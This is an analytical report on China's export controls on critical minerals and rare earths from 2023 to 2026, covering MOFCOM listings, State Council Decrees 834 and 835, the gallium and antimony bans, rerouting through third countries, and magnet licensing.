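On June 22, 2026, MOFCOM added MP Materials and USA Rare Earth to the control list, rather than the unreliable entity list. The two companies are at the centre of American efforts to replace Chinese rare earths. MP Materials runs Mountain Pass in California, the only active rare earth mine and processing site in the United States. USA Rare Earth is developing a mine in Texas and a magnet factory in Oklahoma. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部公告2026年第23号 公布将10家美国实体列入出口管制管控名单决定* (2026), also named eight defence, drone and aerospace companies.

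The choice of list matters because the two companies can still sell to China and invest there, but they lose access to Chinese dual-use items, including those already abroad. The announcement bans organizations and individuals in any country from transferring dual-use items of Chinese origin to them. A German dealer who resold a controlled Chinese metal to MP Materials would therefore be breaking Chinese rules.

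The announcement cites national security and non-proliferation. A ministry spokesperson was more specific, calling the listings a response to an expanded US list of Chinese military companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). The Pentagon had added dozens of companies to that list earlier in June, including the technology groups Alibaba and Baidu. MOFCOM did not explain why it chose the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, but both have close ties to the US government. The Pentagon became MP Materials' largest shareholder in July 2025, and the US government acquired 10 percent of USA Rare Earth in January 2026, according to Kok's *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (2026).

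The practical effect on MP Materials is probably small. Its managers had decided before China's April 2025 restrictions not to buy critical equipment and materials from China, according to Adamas Intelligence's *China blacklists MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, activates export-control whistleblower network*. Analysts quoted by Kok saw the move as restrained, and one noted that China had spared Nvidia and other big chipmakers.

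China's response less clearly matched what provoked it. Being on the Pentagon's list damages a company's reputation and its chances of winning American military contracts, but does not cut off its supplies. On the same day, China's Finance Ministry barred 46 American firms from Chinese government contracts, which was a closer match. The export ban went further, so it does not fit the idea that China withholds supplies only from those who withhold them first. The ban also appears to remain in force, because the November 2026 suspension covered only companies listed in April 2025.

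### Decree 834 and supply-chain investigations

In April 2026 the State Council published two decrees that gave this kind of retaliation a firmer legal basis. State Council regulations outrank the ministry rules behind the unreliable entity list.

Decree 834, published on April 7, deals with supply-chain security. Much of it concerns domestic matters such as stockpiles and early warning of shortages, but Articles 14 and 15, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Moves to Shield Supply Chains and Formalize Retaliation Powers* (2026), concern foreign governments and companies. If a foreign government imposes discriminatory restrictions that harm China's supply chains, officials may limit trade with that country or charge special fees. They may also investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese ones. For such interruptions, the unreliable entity list rules require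 serious damage to a Chinese party, whereas Article 15 also covers conduct that only threatens substantial harm to supply-chain security.

China's Ministry of Commerce issued procedures for these investigations on June 22, the day it listed the rare earth companies. The procedures set no time limit for an investigation and let officials reach a finding without the participation of the company under investigation. A foreign company that buys only uncontrolled goods from China could still lose access to them.

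Article 13 of the decree tells officials to act against anyone who breaches Chinese law by investigating supply chains inside China. It adds no detailed prohibitions and relies on existing rules, such as those on espionage and data security. According to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), ordinary commercial due diligence is unlikely to be a problem, but unapproved audits for forced labour probably would be. American law presumes that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour and bars them unless the importer can prove otherwise. An importer may therefore need evidence for American customs that it can't safely collect in China.

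In August 2026 MOFCOM also acted against organizations that help trace such goods. It put seven American organizations on a separate countermeasures list, six of them in response to sanctions on more than 40 Chinese companies over forced labour, according to CCTV News' *被中方反制的7家美国实体有何来头？* (2026). Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir test materials to see whether they come from Xinjiang, and Altana sells supply-chain maps that US customs officers use. Like TechInsights, these companies supply knowledge about Chinese industry that foreign governments can use in enforcement. Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect depends on such knowledge, and listing the suppliers makes it harder to obtain.

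### Decree 835 and "improper" jurisdiction

Decree 835, published on April 13, deals with foreign laws that reach into China or regulate what Chinese companies do elsewhere. Article 6 sets out what officials must consider in deciding whether such a measure is "improper". Sinocism's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) gives the Chinese text alongside an English translation. The factors are:

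- whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations
- whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct it is regulating
- whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the rights of Chinese citizens and organizations
- any other factor that officials think relevant.

The decree does not define an appropriate connection or specify how to weigh the factors. The Ministry of Justice leads the assessment and may publish its finding. No organization or individual may then carry out the measure or help others do so. Chinese citizens and organizations can apply for an exemption. Debevoise interprets this group to include the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies but not their parent companies abroad.

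Article 8 creates a malicious entity list for foreigners who "promote or participate in" an improper measure. The word "promote" could cover a company that lobbies for sanctions without applying them. Penalties include frozen assets, entry bans, fines, and bans on trade, investment and receiving data from China (Reed Smith, 2026). Officials can extend these penalties to organizations that a listed party controls or helps to run, and the decree sets no ownership threshold, unlike the American 50 percent rule. Officials can also order a particular company not to comply with a foreign measure, and Chinese companies can sue those whose compliance harms them.

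The government has used these powers cautiously. By late August 2026 the Ministry of Justice had announced two findings, both concerning the European Union, according to CMS's *State Council Decree 835* (2026). EU officials investigating subsidies to Nuctech, which makes security scanners, and the online retailer JD.com had asked for information held in China. In the second finding, the ministry objected only to how the EU was gathering information and left it free to continue its case against JD.com. CMS found no public sign that China had put anyone on the malicious entity list or ordered a particular company not to comply. Neither finding concerned American chip controls, although Chinese officials regularly call them long-arm jurisdiction.

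### The blocking order of May 2026

On May 2, 2026, MOFCOM issued China's first order against complying with a foreign sanction. It concerned American sanctions on five Chinese companies, including Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian, for allegedly trading in Iranian oil. Although the order came less than three weeks after Decree 835, MOFCOM issued it under blocking rules from 2021. It forbids Chinese citizens, companies and other organizations to recognize, enforce or comply with the sanctions, according to Reed Smith. MOFCOM argued that the United States was unlawfully interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and third countries.

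Suppose a European bank has a subsidiary in Shanghai that handles payments for Hengli. If the subsidiary keeps the account, the US Treasury could cut the bank off from the American banking system. If it closes the account because of the sanctions, it breaks the blocking order and could face a fine from MOFCOM and a lawsuit from Hengli. The subsidiary can ask Beijing for an exemption, but to grant one, Chinese officials would have to be willing to let the American sanctions work.

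A chip supplier could face a similar conflict. If a Korean company refused to sell memory chips to a Chinese AI firm because of American controls, Beijing could treat the refusal as an interruption of normal transactions. Debevoise considers Article 15 of Decree 834 a possible basis for retaliation against companies that refuse sales to comply with foreign export controls. If the Korean company made the sale, it could lose the American equipment and software it needs to make chips. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's New Countermeasures Regulation* points out that European companies that already have to reconcile American and EU rules may now also face conflicting Chinese rules.

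Companies can sometimes avoid an open conflict by keeping quiet about their reasons. Debevoise advises clients to revise contract terms that explicitly mention foreign sanctions, and to avoid language that could sound discriminatory when announcing a move to suppliers outside China. A company that ends a contract on ordinary commercial grounds is harder to accuse than one that cites an American rule. The Chinese rules may therefore change how companies explain their compliance with foreign rules more than whether they comply.

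### Are the rules defensive?

Beijing argues that these rules respond to pressure that other governments applied first. MOFCOM announced the unreliable entity list after the action against Huawei, and issued the blocking order after Washington had sanctioned the refiners. Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* (2026) notes that the EU adopted its own blocking statute against American sanctions in 1996. One expert quoted by China Daily argued that Decree 835 gives companies the state's backing and will deter foreign governments by raising their costs. Officials have so far left the decree's harshest powers unused, which gives Beijing's argument some support.

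The main criticism concerns Article 4 of the same decree, which claims that China has a right to regulate conduct abroad that has an "appropriate" connection with China. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) says this can be read as a shift from blocking foreign laws to asserting jurisdiction abroad. A blocking statute doesn't need such a clause. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* reads Article 4 more mildly, as authorizing only justified jurisdiction and as separate from the provisions against long-arm jurisdiction. But MOFCOM was already exercising jurisdiction abroad when it told people in every country not to supply Chinese dual-use items to MP Materials.

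China's position is not contradictory on its face, because the decree in principle applies one test to both sides. China and a foreign state each need a connection that is *shidang* ("appropriate") to claim jurisdiction. Where two countries claim jurisdiction over the same conduct, Article 4 suggests treaties or talks. The weakness is that Chinese officials decide what is appropriate in both cases, much as Article 48 of the Export Control Law lets them decide what counts as abuse.

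Two of MOFCOM's measures fit a more definite standard, that a state may control its own goods abroad but may not police other countries' trade. The American sanctions that MOFCOM blocked regulate trade in Iranian oil between Chinese companies and third parties, where the link to the United States may be weak. Its ban on supplying MP Materials applies to goods that came from China. The same standard would let Washington control American-made chips and machines after they leave the United States. It would give China a better argument against American control of chips that foreign factories make with American tools, but Article 49 of China's own dual-use regulations weakens that argument by allowing MOFCOM to control foreign goods made with Chinese technology.

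## Gallium, germanium and graphite, 2023 to 2024

On July 3, 2023, MOFCOM and China's customs agency announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need a licence from August 1. Three days earlier, the Dutch government had published a licensing rule for advanced chipmaking machines, nearly all of which come from ASML. Over the next 17 months, MOFCOM extended the licence requirement to graphite and antimony, then banned the sale of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Because these measures came before the 2025 tariff war, they are a fairly clean test of whether China withholds minerals in response to chip controls.

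### From licences to a ban

The 2023 rule covered the two metals and 12 of their compounds, but not finished products that contain them, according to LexBlog. It applied to every destination. Buyers rushed to stock up before the rule took effect. China exported 7.58 tons of gallium products in July, nearly five times as much as in June, and none in August, according to Global Times. A ministry spokesperson said on September 21 that some exporters had received licences, according to Xinhua's *China approves certain export applications for gallium, germanium* (2023).

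China added graphite in October 2023, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. The new licensing rules covered natural and synthetic graphite, including the rounded particles used in battery anodes. In August 2024 MOFCOM added antimony, a metal used in munitions, flame retardants and semiconductors, along with the technology for smelting it. A week later the ministry said that the policy targeted no particular country and that it would approve exports that met the requirements (Wachtmeister 2025, *China's mineral export restrictions*, Swedish Institute of International Affairs).

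MOFCOM dropped that neutrality in December 2024. On December 2, the United States restricted more chipmaking equipment and memory chips and added 136 Chinese entities to its Entity List. The next day MOFCOM issued *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which took effect immediately. It prohibits exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military uses. It also bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", and requires stricter checks on graphite. Superhard materials, such as synthetic diamond, are used to cut and polish parts in chipmaking. The notice was the first Chinese mineral restriction to single out the United States, according to CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*.

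| Chinese measure | Announced | In force | Chip measure just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium and germanium licences | July 3, 2023 | August 1, 2023 | Dutch rule on chipmaking machines, June 30, 2023 |
| Graphite licences | October 20, 2023 | December 1, 2023 | Tighter US chip controls, October 17, 2023 |
| Antimony licences | August 15, 2024 | September 15, 2024 | None since October 2023 in Wachtmeister's timeline |
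| Ban on sales to the United States | December 3, 2024 | December 3, 2024 | US controls on equipment and memory, December 2, 2024 |

### What the timing proves

Three of the four announcements came within three days of a chip measure, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The fourth, which introduced the antimony licences, had no obvious trigger. Officials must have prepared the controls earlier, because choosing the materials and drafting the technical descriptions would almost certainly take more than three days. The timing is therefore better evidence of why China acted when it did than of why it wanted the controls.

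Wachtmeister suggests that the graphite control may also have been partly a warning to the European Union, which had just opened a subsidy investigation into Chinese electric cars. This is plausible because graphite is important to carmakers.

Chinese customs data show no gallium or germanium exports to the United States or the Netherlands after August 1, 2023, although the rule named no country. Wachtmeister calls this a de facto ban. Before the controls, the Netherlands had received most of China's raw gallium exports. The halt fits a policy of retaliating against the two governments for restricting chipmaking equipment, but Japan had joined the same restrictions and continued to receive gallium. China apparently did not apply the same penalty to every country that joined the restrictions, perhaps because it had other reasons to keep supplying Japanese buyers.

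The December ban is the clearest case of retaliation. The notice cites only national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation, but a ministry spokesperson introduced it by accusing Washington of abusing export controls and weaponizing technology, and Chinese experts quoted by Global Times called it a countermeasure. The 2023 licences look more like a threat, and CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* describes them as largely a warning shot that limited the wider damage. If China meant the warning to deter further chip controls, it failed, since Washington tightened its rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

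### Exports and prices

Wachtmeister compared average monthly exports before each control took effect with the average from a few months afterward until October 2025. In customs terms, "unwrought" metal is raw metal such as ingots, and "wrought" metal has been worked further.

| Material | Change in average monthly exports | Largest rise in European price |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, unwrought | −66% | 365% |
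| Gallium, wrought | −4% | No figure |
| Germanium, wrought | −60% | 400% |
| Antimony, unwrought | −94% | No figure |
| Antimony oxides | −80% | 437% |
| Graphite, natural flake | +2% | 15% |
| Graphite, artificial | +19% | No figure |
| Graphite, spherical | −19% | No figure |

The price figures are peaks, so they overstate the typical increase. The antimony figure also starts from January 2023, and antimony prices were already climbing before China announced its control.

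Graphite buyers felt little overall effect, because there are more suppliers outside China and demand from electric carmakers was weaker than expected. But Chinese exports of natural flake graphite to India stopped when licensing began, and exports of spherical graphite to the United States stopped in May 2025.

Gallium prices inside and outside China have diverged. Inside China, the price of raw gallium rose from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to Schnebele. Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, a CSIS analysis, that the price outside China reached a record $1,850 in April 2026, while Chinese prices had held steady over the previous year. High-purity gallium was selling in Europe for about $2,350 in May 2026, according to SMM's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026).

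Licensing can widen such a gap even if China refuses no applications. An exporter must name a committed end user, so a foreign trader can't easily buy gallium to hold in stock. Schnebele found that this made it hard to rebuild inventories abroad. When foreign stocks run down, buyers outside China compete for what remains, while factories in China can still buy from local producers.

The gap gives Chinese makers of gallium devices a cost advantage, and Wachtmeister thinks this may be one of the aims. Exports of raw gallium fell by two-thirds while exports of worked gallium barely changed, as one would expect if officials wanted to keep more of the processing in China. Wachtmeister also suggests that China may want to slow Western rearmament. Neither aim depends on American chip controls, so China could have reasons to keep the licences even if the United States relaxed its chip controls.

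### The USGS estimate

The most widely quoted estimate of the damage is a $3.4 billion loss of American GDP, which USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) modelled for a year in which China exported no gallium or germanium to anyone.

The model has two stages. The first works out how much metal would remain outside China and what it would cost. China's net exports of gallium in 2022 were about 159 tonnes, out of world production of 638 tonnes. After allowing for stocks and spare capacity elsewhere, USGS calculated that losing those exports would leave the rest of the world with 39.5 percent less gallium. It estimated the price elasticity of demand at −0.53, which means that a 1 percent rise in price reduces purchases by about 0.53 percent. The ratio of the new price to the old one is then:

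(1 − 0.395)^(1 / −0.53) ≈ 2.6

Germanium would become only 26 percent more expensive, mainly because stocks abroad could replace up to 58 percent of the missing exports.

The second stage uses a table of what each of 405 American industries buys from the others. The model finds the set of industry outputs closest to normal that uses no more gallium and germanium than is available. A full gallium cut-off would cost $3.1 billion, or about 0.013 percent of GDP, and a germanium cut-off $0.4 billion. The combined loss would be slightly less than the sum of the two because both would hurt some of the same industries. When USGS varied its assumptions, the combined loss ranged from $1.7 billion to $9 billion.

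Higher gallium prices account for only 6 percent of the gallium loss. Nearly all of the rest comes from goods that factories could not make, and the semiconductor industry bears almost half of the total loss.

The model leaves out some ways of adapting, such as customers switching from fibre-optic cables to wireless links. It also leaves out any shortage of foreign-made devices that contain the metals, which would increase the loss. More importantly, the scenario does not match the December 2024 ban, which left China free to sell to every other country, so the $3.4 billion is not an estimate of what that ban cost.

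Actual supply later came closer to the scenario when China's exports of raw gallium to all countries fell by 94 percent in 2025, according to Hart and Funaiole. The price in Europe rose more than the model had predicted, but American factories did not run short of gallium, as the model had assumed they would. Schnebele estimates that American gallium consumption rose slightly in 2025, to 19,000 kilograms, while imports more than doubled to 25,000 kilograms. Since the modelled loss comes almost entirely from a gallium shortage, the real loss that year was probably far below $3.1 billion.

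*Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, concludes that China raised American costs but failed to gain lasting leverage. The consumption figures support this for 2025, but they are weaker evidence of how long the United States can sustain its consumption. Its main suppliers of raw gallium that year included Germany, Japan and South Korea, which recover the metal from chipmaking scrap, and Hart and Funaiole point out that this scrap ultimately comes from Chinese gallium. Neo Performance Materials, the main North American supplier, has said that a shortage of scrap is holding back its growth. Recycling can stretch the existing supply, but it can't replace new metal indefinitely.

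### The third-country clause

The December 2024 notice also applies outside China. Under its final paragraph, anyone in any country who breaches the notice by passing on items "originally produced in the People's Republic of China" to an American organization or individual faces investigation and legal liability, though the notice specifies no penalty.

While the ban applied, a company in Osaka that bought Chinese gallium and resold it to a factory in Texas would have broken Chinese rules, even though neither party to the sale was Chinese and the gallium had left China legally. If the company had instead made the gallium into laser diodes and sold those to the factory, it appears the clause would not have applied, because the diodes would have been Japanese products.

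China would need a rule on foreign-made goods to control the diodes, such as a de minimis rule or a foreign direct product rule. Its dual-use regulations, which took effect two days before MOFCOM issued the notice, allowed both kinds of rule, but the ministry did not use either until October 2025, and then only for rare earths.

The notice does not explain how much processing changes an item's origin, so it is unclear whether germanium dioxide made by a Belgian refiner from Chinese germanium would still count as Chinese. Belgium has a large germanium refiner, Umicore, and Belgian imports of Chinese germanium rose sharply after the 2023 controls before falling to zero in May 2025. Belgium and Canada together supply more than 93 percent of American imports of germanium dioxide.

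MOFCOM had just condemned the American package of December 2 as long-arm jurisdiction that interfered in trade between China and third countries, yet this clause in its own notice interfered in trade between third countries and the United States. But the clause applied only to goods from China, whereas the American package also controlled some foreign-made chipmaking equipment that had never been in the United States.

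### Rerouting through Thailand and Mexico

Chinese antimony kept reaching American buyers after the ban. The United States imported 3,834 metric tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, more than in almost the previous three years combined, according to *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation published by BNN Bloomberg. Neither country mines much antimony, and each has a single smelter. Both became top-three markets for Chinese antimony in 2025, though neither was in the top ten in 2023.

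A Thai subsidiary of the Chinese producer Youngsun Chemicals shipped at least 3,366 tons of antimony products to the United States between December and May, about 27 times as much as a year earlier. The buyer was a Texas firm that had previously imported most of its antimony trioxide from the Chinese parent company. The shipping records do not prove where the antimony came from, but Thailand and Mexico mine and smelt so little of it that China is the likely source.

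Gallium is easier to hide because buyers need so little. Levi Parker, who runs the American company Gallant Metals, told Reuters how he obtained about 200 kilograms a month from China. Agents bought the metal there, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country under labels such as iron, zinc or art supplies. That rate equals about an eighth of American consumption. Parker wanted more, but larger shipments risked attracting attention. American law does not ban importing gallium from China.

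China began a campaign against smuggling and rerouting in May 2025. MOFCOM accused foreign entities of having "colluded with domestic lawbreakers" to get around its controls. Chinese sellers can face fines, export bans and, in serious cases, more than five years in prison. A lawyer at White & Case told Reuters that sellers may also be liable if they don't properly check who the end user is.

The campaign had some effect. Chinese antimony exports to Thailand fell by 90 percent from their April record and those to Mexico stopped, according to *China Still Keeps Antimony, Germanium Exports to a Strategic Trickle*. Beijing seems to have achieved this mainly through its power over companies in China, which it can prosecute much more easily than a trader in Bangkok. The third-country clause therefore matters less in practice than its wording suggests, though it may still discourage foreign traders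 who depend on Chinese suppliers and need their next licence.

### What the suspension covers

MOFCOM suspended the notice's second clause in November 2025 as part of a wider trade truce. On November 24, 2026, it extended the suspension by two months, to January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Until then, the ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States does not apply, and neither do the stricter checks on graphite.

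Exporters still need the ordinary licences for these minerals, whatever the destination. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the first clause also remains in force, so they may not supply any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. The law firm Pillsbury lists both this ban and the third-country clause as still valid. A German dealer who sold Chinese gallium to an American company for a military radar would therefore still be liable. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), described the extension as "not an elimination of China's export-control regime".

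The White House announced in late 2025 that China would issue general licences amounting to "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". But MOFCOM did not mention the 2023 licences in its suspension notice, and by spring 2026 Hart and Funaiole found no sign that gallium exports to the United States had recovered. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it had generally received permits for customers in Asia and Europe but none for the United States, because its American customers counted as "dual use".

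Hart and Funaiole offer four possible explanations: a backlog of applications, genuine concern about military use, help for Chinese industry, and a wish to keep a bargaining tool. A backlog doesn't explain why AXT got permits for other regions. Concern about the American military could explain AXT's experience, but not the fall in raw gallium exports to the rest of the world. That fall fits better with an effort to help Chinese industry. A wish to keep a bargaining tool is compatible with all of this evidence, so it is hard to test.

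Japan's experience in 2026 shows that mineral exports can stop without a published ban. In February MOFCOM put 20 Japanese companies on its watch list, citing end users it could not verify. Chinese gallium exports to Japan also stopped for four months before resuming (Nurmamat, 2026, *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension*).

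## The April 2025 rare earth licences and the tracking of magnets

The gallium and germanium controls mainly affected specialist buyers. The rare earth licensing rules that followed in April 2025 stopped car production lines within weeks, because carmakers depend on rare earth magnets. China has since added a national system that tracks who makes and buys these magnets.

### Announcement No. 18

On April 4, 2025, MOFCOM and the customs agency introduced an export licence requirement, effective immediately, for seven medium and heavy rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) covers the metals, their alloys, oxides and other compounds, and "targets", the pieces of metal from which chipmakers deposit thin films. It names no country, so exporters need a licence for every destination.

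The list also includes samarium-cobalt magnets and neodymium magnets that contain terbium or dysprosium. Neodymium itself is not on the list, so a neodymium magnet without either element needs no licence. The controlled magnets are the heat-resistant ones used in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. According to Pillsbury, MOFCOM later exempted electronic components and products made from controlled magnets. A phone assembled in Shenzhen should therefore need no licence, even if its speaker contains dysprosium.

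Exporters must state on the customs declaration whether their goods are controlled. If customs officers doubt the answer, they hold the shipment while they investigate, which can delay even uncontrolled magnets.

Two days before China announced the licences, President Trump announced new tariffs on most of America's trading partners, including an extra 34 percent on Chinese goods. *Explainer-China is restricting mineral exports. How does its export control system work?* (Jackson, 2025) described the licences as part of China's retaliation. Adamas Intelligence's *China REE Export Restrictions* (2025) also links them to the tariffs, though it cites a rate of 145 percent that Washington reached only the following week. The American licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip also came later in April, so it can't have prompted the Chinese licences.

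The April licences are harder to defend as deterrence than the gallium controls because they came in response to tariffs, which limit what China can sell but do not cut off anything it needs to buy. They also affected many countries that had taken no new action against China.

China gave a different reason for the controls, which a ministry spokesperson said would protect national security and fulfil non-proliferation obligations, according to CGTN's *China announces export control measures on certain rare earth-related items* (2025). These materials do have military uses, and some of China's conduct fits this explanation. Jackson mentions reports that China warned South Korean companies that April not to sell equipment containing Chinese rare earths to American defence firms. But a concern about weapons does not explain why China acted two days after the tariffs. It also does not explain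 what MOFCOM requested in October 2026. Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026) reported that MOFCOM offered to keep easing licences for Europe and asked in return for help with Chinese companies' own licence cases. The military uses are probably a real concern, but China has also used the licences for other purposes.

### Applying for a licence

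Only the Chinese exporter can apply, but much of the information has to come from the foreign buyer. A typical application has six steps:

1. The exporter works out whether its product is on the list. It can ask MOFCOM, but Inside Retail Asia's *Why are China's rare earth controls rattling exporters* (2026) found the official answers vague. They did not confirm whether any individual product needed a licence.
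2. The buyer provides the end-user certificate and the promise about resale that the Export Control Law requires. The importer and end user also declare that the use is not military. The Trade Commissioner Service's *Navigating China's export control license application*, a Canadian government guide, warns that MOFCOM may want the Canadian government to certify some documents.
3. The exporter adds the sales contract, a technical description or test report, and proof of its managers' identities. It submits everything to the provincial commerce department, which checks the file and forwards it to MOFCOM within two working days, according to Advanced Magnets' *Export License for Rare Earth Magnets, Dual-use Items*.
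4. MOFCOM reviews the application. Jackson reports that a decision can involve at least five officials in up to three agencies. The official limit is 45 working days, but people in the industry said that a licence took two to three months or longer.
5. If MOFCOM approves, the exporter normally receives a licence for one shipment to one end user and shows it to customs. A change of end user or end use requires a new application.
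6. After shipment, the exporter must report when the goods arrived, and how the buyer installed and used them. This duty comes from Article 18 of the dual-use regulations, in CSET's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026).

Incomplete or inconsistent paperwork is one of the commonest causes of delay, according to Zhou (2026), whose law firm helps European buyers prepare it.

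### What foreign buyers have to disclose

The regulations let MOFCOM ask for "other materials" beyond the listed documents, and its officials have used this freedom widely. *For rare earth trade, German firms are handing over secrets*, a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint, cites people who had seen the forms that German companies filled in. They said officials wanted product photos showing where the minerals were, manufacturing diagrams and customer details. In some cases, officials also asked for annual production figures for the past three years and forecasts for the next three.

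Matthew Swallow of Magnet Applications, a British company, said MOFCOM rejected several of the company's requests in April 2025 "due to a lack of end-user verification". He said the company then began sending photos of magnets in production, details of their final use and information about its customers, and obtained several approvals. Datamar News' *China Demands Sensitive Information in Exchange for Rare Earth Exports, Companies Warn* quotes Swallow as saying that customers were right to worry about exposure and advising them to leave trade secrets out of their submissions.

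Other companies may have less choice. The Asia Society reports that officials have asked some applicants for chemical compositions and processing methods. A competitor with this information could copy a product and identify its buyers. Jackson found that some importers had stopped buying from China because they considered the required end-user profiles too sensitive to share.

A second worry is what Beijing itself can learn from the applications. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, told Bloomberg that they probably help Beijing to map the defence industries of NATO countries. They could also show which manufacturers have a single supplier or small stocks. Germany's embassy gave China further information, a list of priority companies, in the hope of faster approvals. The German government knew less about its own industry than Beijing did, because companies did not answer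 the economy ministry's questionnaires. The European Commission's *Monitoring tool for licences application on goods targeted by export restrictions* (2025) describes a European Union website meant to fill such gaps, where companies can record their licence requests and any problems.

These accounts describe a danger rather than a known leak. Some of the questions also have a legitimate purpose, because an official checking whether a buyer will resell magnets to an arms maker needs some idea of how many the buyer uses. According to Bloomberg's sources, Chinese officials have indicated that they will suspect companies that order more than they need of smuggling for military purposes or to the United States. But China can also use the same production figures to work out how long a factory could run without new supplies, and the rule against large orders prevents the factory from building a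 reserve.

### The magnet shortage of 2025

Customs data show that Chinese magnet exports fell almost at once, to about 1,240 tonnes in May 2025, roughly three-quarters less than a year earlier. They recovered to about 3,200 tonnes in June and 6,100 tonnes in August, which was more than in August 2024. These totals include magnets that need no licence, so exports of the controlled types probably fell further.

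The review period alone could have caused much of this. If MOFCOM accepted an application on April 7, the first working day after the announcement, the 45 working days for review ran until about June 11. The new rule had no transition period, so buyers could not stock up beforehand the way gallium buyers had in July 2023.

Carmakers had small stocks and ran short within weeks. Ford stopped making the Explorer in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of the Swift in Japan, reportedly for the same reason. Jackson and Jin, in *China increases scrutiny over rare earth magnets with new tracking system*, also found delays affecting semiconductor companies.

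In June JL Mag, a large Chinese magnet maker, said it had obtained licences for customers in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. The Standard's *China rare earths magnets maker says it has received export licences* noted that this came shortly after American and Chinese negotiators reached a deal in London. The first review periods were also ending around then, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery was due to the deal.

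Some buyers continued to have trouble even as total exports recovered. In September 2025 the European Chamber of Commerce in China surveyed 22 companies and found that MOFCOM had approved only 19 of their 141 applications, or 13 percent. The companies expected 46 production shutdowns that month and another ten by December. The survey was small, and companies with problems may have been more likely to answer it. Some of the unapproved applications may also have been pending rather than refused.

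Even so, the survey is compatible with the export figures, because total tonnage can return to normal while many small buyers go short. Bloomberg found that large German manufacturers, including the carmakers, were getting licences fast enough to keep working, and that most of the shutdowns were at small and medium-sized firms. The embassy's priority list had helped the large companies and left out those without lobbyists.

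MOFCOM says it promptly approves applications for civilian use, according to China Services Info's *Ministry rare earth export applications approved*. In a business survey cited in the same article, 36 percent of respondents planned to work with suppliers to develop more capacity outside China, and 43 percent had not decided how to respond.

### General licences and the rules today

The April 2025 licensing rules have never been suspended or replaced. China suspended only its newer October rules, according to China Briefing's *How Will China's Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* (2025), although President Trump called the rare earth issue settled after meeting Xi in October 2025. The two-month extension of that suspension to January 10, 2027, which AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported, also covers only the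 October rules. Exporters still needed licences for the seven elements on December 1, 2026, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

The main change has been the general licence, which covers repeated shipments. Xi and Trump's meeting helped bring it about. MOFCOM issued the first general licences for rare earths in December 2025. They were year-long permits for individual customers, according to The Financial Express' *China issues first batch of streamlined rare earth export licences*. JL Mag received them for nearly all its clients, and two other magnet makers, Ningbo Yunsheng and Beijing Zhong Ke San Huan, received them for some of theirs. A fourth producer, Ningbo Jintian Copper, followed within days, according to *Another Chinese rare earth producer gets streamlined licence for magnet exports*.

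The exporter must qualify for these licences, although they are often described as a benefit for trusted buyers. The regulations require it to have an internal compliance system, a record of exporting the items, and fairly stable sales channels and end users, which it must describe to MOFCOM. A foreign buyer that is new to the market or wants to change supplier may therefore still need a licence for each shipment. MOFCOM made the first batch of general licences valid for much less than the three years the regulations allow. Ji and Wong reported in *China confirms issuing first general licences rare earth exports* that business groups asked for more guidance when MOFCOM confirmed it had begun issuing the licences.

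A general licence removes most of the delay, which did the worst damage in 2025. But China keeps most of its information about buyers, and MOFCOM can suspend or revoke the licence if it decides that circumstances have changed.

European buyers also have a "green channel" for faster review, but Zhou wrote in April 2026 that its practical effect was still unclear. China and the EU discussed the subject again in Beijing that October and announced that China would speed up exports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026).

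In June 2026, China exported 1,700 tonnes of rare earths and related products to the United States, 49 percent less than a year earlier, and 1,600 tonnes to Japan, 43.8 percent less. Exports to the Netherlands more than doubled to 1,400 tonnes, according to China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026). These figures are weak evidence about the licences because they include materials that don't need one, but they do show that American and Japanese buyers have not shared in any general recovery.

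### The traceability system

In June 2024, ten months before the new licences, China announced plans to trace rare earth products. It started the system on June 1, 2025, during the magnet shortage. Companies must enter their transaction volumes and customers' names in a national database, according to SMM's *Rare Earth Product Traceability System Mandated from June 1* (2025).

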